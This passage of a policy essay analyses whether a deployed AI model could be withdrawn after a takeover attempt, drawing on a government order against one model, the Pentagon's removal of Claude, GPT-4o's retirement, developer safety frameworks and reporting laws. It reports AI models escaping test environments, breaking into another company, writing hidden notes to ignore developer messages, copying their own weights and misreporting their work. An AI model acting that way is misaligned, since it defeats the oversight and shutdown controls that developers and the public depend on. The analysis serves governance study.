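Officials now know that they can take a leading model offline. Before June, they would have had to work out which law to use and whether the company would obey. The Commerce Department found a legal route that needed no sign-off from other departments, and Anthropic complied within hours while publicly disagreeing. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary process for reviewing models. OpenAI had already restricted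 GPT-5.6 without an order. After acting on one narrow jailbreak, the government would also find it awkward to explain leaving a model on sale after a takeover attempt.

The financial outcome supports the same conclusion. Anthropic kept growing even though it lost its best product for two and a half weeks. Developers and officials now have less reason to expect that a withdrawal would ruin the company, at least if it is short and affects only one model.

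The reaction could still make officials more reluctant to order a withdrawal. The five senators argued that customers who cannot count on American models will turn to Chinese ones, and wrote that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the order. They did not show that the order caused the rise, but officials who want to stay ahead of China will take the argument seriously. The senators wanted a law with clear standards and did not oppose intervention itself. Such a law would make a justified withdrawal easier to defend.

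Orders like this may also lead companies to share less with the government. A legal expert quoted by Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would cooperate with government testing if it could result in such an order. In June the warning came from Amazon, which could test Fable 5 because the model was on public sale. But the first people to learn of a takeover attempt would probably work for the developer, and they might report it later or more cautiously if they expected to lose the model the same day. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity reduces this problem only if the company counts the model's own behaviour as malicious.

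Both effects could be real, because the precedent makes it easier to switch a model off in the first few days, while the complaints from customers and Congress make it harder to keep it off. FutureSearch estimated on June 18 that Fable 5 would most likely return around July 22, but it came back three weeks before that date.

OpenAI's July incident was an early test of the precedent. Less than six weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI admitted that its models, including Sol, had broken into another company. This was much stronger evidence of danger than Amazon's report, and the behavior was unprompted. Yet Sol stayed on sale. Officials may have seen no need for an order because OpenAI was cooperating and soon locked away IM1. They may also have been wary of a second fight so soon.

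## Removing a model people rely on: Claude at the Pentagon and GPT-4o in ChatGPT

The June order removed Fable 5 before customers had built much around it. Two other removals involved models that people had used for more than a year. In February 2026, the US government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude models, which were part of military operations. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a popular older model, from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests and retired it six months later. Nobody suspected either model of seeking power, but these cases give some idea of how long people take to give up a model and why they resist.

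### Why the government dropped Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted the same terms from four leading AI companies.

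On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because it makes little sense to call a company a danger to the military while insisting that the military needs its product. A government that depends on a model might also use the Defense Production Act to stop a developer from withdrawing it.

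Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the phase-out. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products.

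This is the closest real example of a large customer withdrawing a whole model family, because the order covered everything Anthropic made. But the dispute was about contract terms, and the government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

### Days for civilian agencies, months for the Pentagon

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude at about the same time as it told staff to find out what depended on it, so it either expected to lose little or had not thought much about what it might lose.

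Hours after Trump's order, US Central Command used Claude in strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Two sources also told CBS News that the military had used Claude in the strikes. Futurism's *Killer Claude*, drawing on the *Washington Post*, reports that Claude had been part of the Maven Smart System since 2024. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, produces coordinates for missile strikes and ranks the targets by importance.

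None of this violated the order, which gave the military six months to stop using Claude. But the military was using Claude in combat just after Hegseth had called its maker a risk to national security.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. A swap is that quick only if the replacement is already cleared for the network. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that until shortly before the ban, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Anthropic received its top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. Bloomberg's *Pentagon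 Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations to other models.

Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10, nine days after the Pentagon's own deadline. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Maven, the system most involved in combat, had switched months earlier, probably because it got the most attention.

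Michael also said that Maven's users liked ChatGPT much more than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had written the memo that justified the ban, so he had reason to describe the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. That complaint was mostly about the Pentagon's platform, which did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, so it is weak evidence about whether the new models were worse.

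Michael thought that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, and the Pentagon now uses several. If one of them attempted a takeover, the Pentagon could switch to an already cleared model from another company, which it could not easily do in February.

The dispute also showed that a developer has little control over copies on a classified network. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But the California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and could not see what users asked it. If Claude attempted a takeover somewhere else, Anthropic would therefore have to persuade the Pentagon to switch off the military's copies and search their records for similar attempts, possibly during a war.

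### What the courts did

The Pentagon had used two different laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on March 26, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports. She ruled for it again in a final ruling on August 27. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

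Lin's ruling relied partly on how officials had behaved. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally approved the designation, Michael sent Anthropic a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". By April, according to news reports that the ruling cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. Officials who believed that Anthropic might sabotage their systems would be very unlikely to do these things.

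The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government and refused on April 8 to suspend the designation. It weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one, which let the Pentagon continue removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

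The civilian ban seems to have been less durable. Will (2026) reports in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that a government-wide purchasing deal still offered Claude at $1 per user in September and had been extended to October 31.

The appeals court's reasoning would help a government that wanted to remove a model for safety reasons. A takeover attempt would be a much stronger reason for removal than a dispute over contract terms, so judges would probably be even less willing to interfere. But the court deferred to the military's judgement about which AI it needs, so the same reasoning could protect a military that decided to keep a dangerous model.

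### GPT-4o removed, restored and retired

OpenAI changed or removed GPT-4o three times, and users objected far more to losing the model than to losing a faulty version. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them too readily. On April 28, it began returning everyone to the previous version. This rollback was a local patch, and it worked because the update had caused the fault. Users kept a model almost identical to the one they knew, so they had little reason to protest.

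On August 7, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The next day, after an outcry, Sam Altman said that paying users would get it back. OpenAI (2026) later said it restored the model because some users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes this style as people-pleasing and says that some users had become attached to the model.

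OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day. Users protested again under #keep4o, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* notes, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers could still build on it through OpenAI's programming interface, so removing it from ChatGPT was a much smaller step than withdrawing the model.

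The 0.1% figure makes the attachment look rarer than it was. It is a share of all users, but OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If, hypothetically, 5% of users were paying, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o used it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% is several hundred thousand people. The figure also dates from after other models had been the default for six months, so it probably understates how many people missed GPT-4o in August.

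| Change | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in civilian agencies | Several agencies blocked it | From the same day to about a week |
| Claude in the Pentagon's classified work | About 90% of the work moved to other models | 195 days |
| GPT-4o's flattering update | OpenAI began returning users to the previous version | 3 days |
| GPT-4o in August 2025 | OpenAI removed it, then promised it back to paying users | 1 day |
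| GPT-4o in early 2026 | OpenAI announced the retirement, then carried it out | 15 days, or 64 for some business uses |

OpenAI's reversal in August is weaker evidence of users' power than it looks. Restoring the model cost the company little, because it still had the weights, could run them cheaply enough to offer the model to subscribers, and might otherwise have lost some of those subscribers. Restoring a model after a takeover attempt would mean accepting the danger again, and a developer would need a much better reason than complaints about tone.

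### Three kinds of dependence

People can depend on a model because their work would stop without it, because switching would be expensive, or because they like it. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model would face all three kinds of dependence, but a good substitute would help much more with some than with others.

Withdrawing a model can stop operations that rely on it. The Iran strikes are the best example, though they might have continued without Claude. American forces planned air strikes long before Maven used Claude, but by 2026 their staff and procedures assumed it was there, and no commander wanted to find out during a war how well they could manage without it. A ready substitute removes most of this obstacle to withdrawal, as Maven's move to other models suggests. To be ready, the substitute must be cleared for the same network and tested on the same job. A better commercially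 available model does not help a targeting team if it would take months to approve.

The substitute also has to be safe to use. The Pentagon could replace Claude with models from OpenAI and xAI because its complaint was about Anthropic. After a takeover attempt, customers could not be sure that rivals' models did not have the same fault.

Switching to a different model involves work such as retraining staff, rewriting instructions, testing the results and rebuilding software. Organisations need a substitute, but most of this work begins once they have one. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations temporary access to older models while they adapt. When the company retired two little-used models from ChatGPT in 2026, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to OpenAI.

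Notice like this makes an ordinary retirement easier, but a developer could not safely give 90 days' notice after a takeover attempt. Customers would have to pay for the switch all at once, and their services would be interrupted until it was finished. They could reduce that cost by sending some of their work to a second model beforehand, as the Pentagon now does, but many would probably not do this because they would be paying every month for protection they may never need.

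**Personal attachment.** Offering a substitute does little to satisfy users who are attached to a particular model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, its users already had GPT-5, which OpenAI considered better, but they still asked for the old model. Attachment became less of an obstacle over the next six months, either because people got used to other models or because too few users were still attached to GPT-4o to matter to OpenAI.

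Users who are attached to a model can't keep it running themselves, because they don't control the servers. They influence the developer by complaining and cancelling their subscriptions. I expect a hospital or an army would have much more say over a withdrawal, even if it complained less loudly.

### Would people give up more for safety?

People may accept more after a takeover attempt than these cases suggest. The military lost Claude over contract terms, and ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o because OpenAI wanted them to use newer models. Neither group had much reason to fear the model it was losing. Similarly, people accept delays and costs for aircraft safety that they would resent if an airline imposed them to simplify its timetable.

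The flattering GPT-4o update gives this objection some support. OpenAI removed it because it was bad for users, and users didn't protest. But they also got a near-identical replacement within days, so we can't tell whether they accepted the removal because of OpenAI's reason or because of the replacement.

Being willing to withdraw a model doesn't shorten the technical work of replacing it. If Pentagon officials had been terrified of Claude in February, they could have unplugged it immediately, but they would have had no other system in wide use on their classified networks. They would have had to choose between running a model they feared and fighting without one. Either choice could have led to deaths, so a concern for safety would not have been enough to decide between them.

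People also have to believe in the danger. In March, Michael's memo described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat", yet the Pentagon used Claude for months afterwards. Either officials did not believe the memo, as Lin concluded, or they believed it but thought their need for Claude outweighed the threat. After a takeover attempt, customers who needed the model would probably argue that the danger was exaggerated, and some would sincerely believe this as long as the incident remained ambiguous. The events of July did not test this, because OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale.

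Even customers who believed the model was dangerous might want to keep it, because most of the harm from a takeover would fall on other people. Suppose that going without the model for a month would cost a hospital group $10 million, and that keeping it adds a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The expected harm to the world is $100 million, ten times the cost of stopping. If the hospital group would bear a hundred-thousandth of that harm, its own expected loss is only $1,000. These numbers are invented, but for almost any single customer, the expected harm to the world would be much larger than its own expected loss. A hospital group that cares about the rest of the world might still stop using the model, but stopping would be easier if every other customer had to stop too.

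The objection is probably right about attachment. Few people would defend a model's pleasant manner after it had tried to seize power, and a developer could ignore those who did. The objection is partly right about switching costs, which people would accept more willingly if they were frightened. It is least convincing for operations that have no tested substitute. Even a frightened government might order most users to stop immediately but let the military and other critical services phase the model out, as Trump did in February, although another attempt could do the most damage in those services.

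## Competitive pressure and what developers have promised

A hospital that keeps using a dangerous model passes most of the risk on to other people. The company selling the model does too, and it could also lose customers to rivals by withdrawing the model. A promise made before any incident could help, because executives would have to break it publicly to keep the model running. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published safety frameworks, but most of the promises in them concern whether to release a model. The frameworks are much vaguer about what the company would do if a model already in use acted against it.

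### What the frameworks require after an incident

Frameworks of this kind are usually based on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies, lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the protections are ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and company leaders can accept or reject the advice of an internal safety group. A takeover attempt might not trigger such a rule, because it would reveal something about how the model uses its abilities, which may be exactly those the company measured before release.

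OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, comes closer. It covers loss of control, which OpenAI defines to include a model evading its developer's controls, so a takeover attempt would clearly count. OpenAI's teams investigate incidents and, if necessary, "take action to mitigate and contain" them. Either withdrawing the model or closing one network route would fulfil that promise. A separate incident response plan contains the detailed procedures and may be more specific. OpenAI also records why it considers each model's risks acceptable and what might later undermine that reasoning. A takeover attempt ought to undermine it, but the framework's passage on this does not commit OpenAI to withdrawing the model.

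Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has no clause about a deployed model that turns against the company. The closest it comes is recommending that all developers of models that people rely on heavily, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, make a strong argument that the models will not do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic would struggle to make that argument about Claude after a takeover attempt. But its own plan is only to describe the risks in regular reports. Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard but "cannot make guarantees".

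The policy is firmer about disclosure. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally could pose much greater misalignment risks than any it has already analysed. Anthropic would almost certainly be using any widely used Claude model internally too, so a takeover attempt by one would probably trigger this requirement. The public would then get an explanation within about a month, whether or not Anthropic had withdrawn the model. Anthropic also wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in cases the policy does not cover. It had clarified in April that it was always free to pause, but neither statement obliges it to do so.

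OpenAI's promises since July are more exact about speed, at least in research. Under its August rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company went further on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a system called Control Room can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the most capable research models stop too. This would have helped in September, when an automatic shutdown failed.

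But a fast switch is useful only if someone decides to use it, and the 35-second promise applies to research models. For models intended for customers, OpenAI requires a safety review before employees use them and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* likewise calls for a structured safety argument before a training run continues. These checks make it less likely that a dangerous model reaches customers, but they don't cover what happens to a dangerous model that customers are already using.

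OpenAI has also set deadlines for telling the public about misbehaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that it will disclose simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, will take longer, although OpenAI may publish an initial notice. A takeover attempt would probably be complex. In one of the six incidents, an unreleased relative of Astra was summarising its earlier work and included notes to itself with directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Astra had then been on sale for about two weeks. The new disclosure procedure doesn't cover which related models OpenAI should stop after such an incident.

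### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was stricter. The company had originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the necessary safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy set out the protections needed at each level of capability to keep risk acceptable. On February 24, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy without the commitment to pause. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

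The policy describes this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on leading models. This is a serious argument, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it. It applies to withdrawing a model as well as to pausing the training of a new one.

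The new policy includes some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors' progress and safety measures. They take effect once Anthropic has a model that could replace its research staff at a competitive cost, or once AI has begun to speed up its own progress dramatically. If Anthropic clearly leads at that point, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs. It makes no such promise if a close rival lacks strong safety measures, which is the situation OpenBrain's leaders think they face in *AI 2027*.

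Anthropic can also justify a risk by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies have already created, which the policy calls marginal risk analysis. A rival lowering its safeguards doesn't automatically lower Anthropic's, but it makes the same level of risk easier to defend. When Anthropic makes this argument, it has to publish how it compares with competitors and acknowledge the full risk. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The chief executive therefore could not decide alone to keep a model caught attempting a takeover on the grounds that rivals' models were just as bad.

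Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a participant argued that the old commitments had clearly read as unconditional, so making them depend on competitors was a massive change.

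Anthropic dropped its old promise after less than two and a half years. By its own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it never had to act on the promise. It could also drop a promise to withdraw a model caught attempting a takeover, since its board can approve a new policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic would have to publish the change, which would be embarrassing in the week after a takeover attempt, but the embarrassment might harm it less than withdrawing the model would.

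### The cost to the company and the cost to everyone else

The following example, again with invented numbers, illustrates the conflict. Suppose a developer has patched a model caught attempting a takeover, and the patched model still has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. Society's expected loss is $100 billion. If the developer would bear 1% of any loss, its own expected loss is only $1 billion. Withdrawing the model would cost it $5 billion in sales and ground lost to competitors, slightly less than Anthropic's revenue for one month in the third quarter of 2026. The developer is therefore $4 billion better off, in expectation, if it keeps the model.

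More generally, a company that considers only its own costs withdraws the model if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the risk, *s* is the company's share of the loss, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of withdrawing. With the figures above, the company withdraws only if the risk is over 5%. If it bore the whole loss, it would withdraw at anything over 0.05%. For any risk between those two figures, the company keeps a model that it would have withdrawn if it had to pay for all the damage.

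Everyone in this example is honest, and the executives keep the model even though they know the risk exactly. If they underestimated the risk, as people with a lot to lose from a withdrawal might, the gap would be wider.

### When customers move to a rival

Withdrawing the model may also achieve less than it seems to. Suppose all the customers move to rival models that carry a 0.9% risk. Society's expected loss then falls by $10 billion, from $100 billion to $90 billion. If the disruption costs customers more than that, society would have been better off with the patch.

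| Where the customers go | Expected loss that remains | Saving from withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| They stop using such models | $0 | $100 billion |
| Half stop, half move to rivals with a 0.9% risk | $45 billion | $55 billion |
| All move to rivals with a 0.9% risk | $90 billion | $10 billion |
| All move to rivals with a 0.1% risk | $10 billion | $90 billion |
| All move to rivals with a 1.1% risk | $110 billion | −$10 billion |

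There is some evidence that rivals are not much safer. UK AISI found that all five models it tested cheated, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents of their models reaching real organisations during tests. But a takeover attempt is much stronger evidence against the model that made it than against any other. An executive who says that a rival is 90% as dangerous is assuming that most of the fault lies in methods the whole industry uses, and so could not also reassure customers by blaming one rogue copy.

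The calculation also assumes that the risk comes from customers' use and follows them to the rival, but much of it may come from use inside the developer. Suppose internal use accounts for 80% of each model's risk. The rival already runs its own model internally, whatever the first company does, so the new customers add only a fifth of the rival's 0.9% risk, or $18 billion of expected loss. Withdrawing the first model everywhere, including inside the company, then saves $82 billion. If the company cuts off customers but keeps using the model itself, it saves just $2 billion. The substitution argument is therefore a fairly good reason not to bother withdrawing the model only from customers, but a poor reason to keep using it internally.

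Over a longer period, a rival with more revenue could build dangerous models faster. But if developers expect to lose any model caught in a takeover attempt, they have a reason to spend more on preventing such attempts.

### Reasons a company might withdraw anyway

The developer in the example is only $4 billion better off keeping the model, and several things could outweigh that.

Liability could lead a developer to withdraw the whole model family if it expected a catastrophe to ruin it. Suppose the developer is worth $700 billion and a $10 trillion loss would wipe it out. It would then bear 7% of the loss instead of 1%, which would raise its expected cost to $7 billion and make withdrawal the cheaper choice. But a bankrupt company can't pay more than it has, so a loss ten times as large would not make it any more careful.

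A failed takeover attempt may do little damage, leaving few people with a reason to sue. The attempt would matter more in a later lawsuit, because a company that had kept selling the model could hardly claim it was unaware of the danger. Lawsuits so far seem to encourage developers to fix models more than to withdraw them. Platformer describes a study by the evaluation lab Transluce in which GPT-4o explicitly endorsed suicide in 2% of simulated conversations with users in distress, while current models from leading developers never did. Platformer connects the improvement to lawsuits over users' deaths, though developers faced other pressures too. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents of agents escaping test environments and is seeking a court order requiring safeguards.

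The cost of reputational damage is harder to estimate, but smaller incidents matter more to it than catastrophes do. If keeping the model carried a 10% chance of a second public incident, and that incident would drive away $40 billion of business, the expected cost would be $4 billion, enough to cancel the advantage of keeping the model. A company that sells to banks and hospitals might find those odds realistic.

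In late September, OpenAI cancelled a release over a much less serious fault. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A developer that cared only about the next month's sales might have released it, but customers also dislike a model that misreports its own work, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra on sale. OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. Like OpenAI's training pauses, the cancellation caused a delay but took nothing away from existing customers.

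Employees could press a developer to withdraw the models by threatening to leave, because leading researchers are hard to replace. Anthropic has promised to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously. At OpenAI, employees who think an incident should be public can appeal to senior leaders. These arrangements would make it difficult to keep an attempt secret within the company. They are less likely to force a withdrawal, since many employees own shares and would also lose money if the models were withdrawn.

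The threat of regulation gives a company a reason to withdraw a model voluntarily only if being forced to withdraw it would be worse. If there is an even chance that the government orders the model offline at once, staying on sale is worth $2 billion on average instead of $4 billion, which is still more than the company would get by volunteering. The company would volunteer only if an order cost it at least $4 billion more than a voluntary withdrawal, perhaps because the suspension would last longer or come with stricter conditions. Anthropic reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5 in June, but it considered the problem minor and might agree more readily after a takeover attempt.

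### Making it cheaper to stop

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a wider problem for developers: no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, but both would rather both stop than both continue.

An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, was an attempt to change this. Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, all from employees of leading AI companies. Platformer's list of signers includes Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that ever becomes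 necessary. They did not ask anyone to stop. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that companies and countries would need a way to check that everyone else was keeping to an agreement.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought that separating the groundwork from any immediate slowdown was one of the letter's cleverest moves, because it let more people sign. It also means the signers committed their companies to nothing. Platformer reports that some investors called the talk of a slowdown an attempt at regulatory capture, in which the leading companies get rules that keep out competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, but it does not explain why so many ordinary employees signed.

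An agreement of this kind would remove only part of the cost of withdrawing a model. Suppose $3 billion of the $5 billion cost is lost sales and $2 billion comes from falling behind in research. If rivals slow their research too, the company saves the $2 billion, but the other $3 billion is still more than its $1 billion expected loss. Rivals could keep selling to its former customers, and an agreement not to do so would look like a cartel.

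Stopping internal use, by contrast, would mostly set back the company's research. If 80% of the risk comes from internal use, the company's own share of that risk is $0.8 billion. That is too little to justify stopping if the company would lose $2 billion of ground to rivals, but enough if an agreement cut that loss to almost nothing. So the letter's proposal could help most with stopping internal use, which is probably the most important part of a withdrawal. However, rivals whose own models had done nothing wrong would also have to slow down, and they might agree only if they thought their models had the same fault.

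OpenAI has since backed several versions of the idea. It wants mandatory national safety rules, with voluntary standards among the leading developers in the meantime. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by companies and for government measures that change companies' incentives. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman propose shared safety standards but also credit competition with driving progress.

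### Is control futile?

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that all such efforts are futile, including kill switches and pauses in research. Most apply in only one country, and many have no effect on models that people run on their own machines. He puts the American lead at a few months at most. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that he considers a rival to the best American ones. A Czech company, Aisle, had used a smaller model with better software around it to reproduce Mythos's results in finding software flaws. Schneier concludes that governments should concentrate on defence and promise not to ban models with strong hacking abilities.

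Schneier's best example is Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents attacked it, the company could not use the leading American models to analyse the attack, because OpenAI and Anthropic both limit how customers can use their models for cybersecurity, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. He thinks American companies limit access partly because they fear a government ban. In his view, that fear already affects what they sell and harms defenders.

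The argument is strong when the danger is a criminal with a powerful tool, since the criminal can switch to Kimi K3, but much weaker when a model itself tries to seize power. Schneier writes that many models could have done what OpenAI's did, but Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Opus 4.8 showed that being able to attack is different from being inclined to. He also attributes the attack to a misunderstanding of the task, but the later outside investigation does not support that explanation.

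A developer can also switch off the copies on its own servers, including those it uses for research, whatever happens in China. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls would have prevented many of the recent incidents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that control is futile. Schneier is right about models whose weights are public, because nobody can recall them. Such models will probably remain available. Willison notes that even Anthropic, which worries about their misuse, says it has never advocated banning them.

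Withdrawing the caught model could also weaken defenders just when they might be expecting another attack, if it were the best tool for finding and fixing security flaws. OpenAI wants defenders to have advanced AI as soon as possible, and officials in RAND's exercises said much the same about rogue agents. But defenders could hardly trust a model that had just attacked its own developer to protect them from its other copies. They would need a model from somewhere else, as Hugging Face did in July, and they would lose less time if they had already tested one.

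## Laws that could force a withdrawal

A legal obligation could lead a developer to withdraw a dangerous model even when it would lose money by doing so. Some laws require developers to report incidents, and others would require them to keep the technical means to switch their models off. A law can also let officials order a withdrawal, or give someone grounds to ask a court for one. The reporting and shutdown requirements make a withdrawal easier, but only an official order or a court judgment can force an unwilling company to carry one out.

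One example helps to compare these laws. A developer sells a model in Europe and the United States. Its staff catch one instance copying the model's weights to an outside server, where nobody could shut the model down, and stop it in time. The developer cancels that instance's credentials, closes the network route and calls the incident isolated. Nobody is harmed and no outsider notices. The developer keeps using the same weights to serve customers and do internal research.

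### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must report most incidents within 15 days and imminent threats within 24 hours, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). They must also assess catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight, and summarise these assessments every quarter.

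Most of the incidents that SB 53 lists involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. One category requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test meant to provoke it and must show materially greater catastrophic risk. An instance that secretly copied its own weights would probably qualify. But the developer is the first to judge whether the model deceived anyone and how much risk this revealed, so a developer that sincerely believed the incident was isolated could decide that it had nothing to report.

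Fifteen days is also long enough for a developer to finish choosing which models to keep before the state knows there is a choice to make. OpenAI took ten days after the July 19 alert to shut down IM1's whole family. If RAND's exercises are a guide, officials might feel less urgency by the time they find out.

New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

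SB 53 gives the state no power to order a withdrawal, so the developer still decides which models to withdraw. The law could help indirectly because it protects employees who report safety concerns, and in the example those employees are best placed to contradict the company's account.

### How Article 93 works

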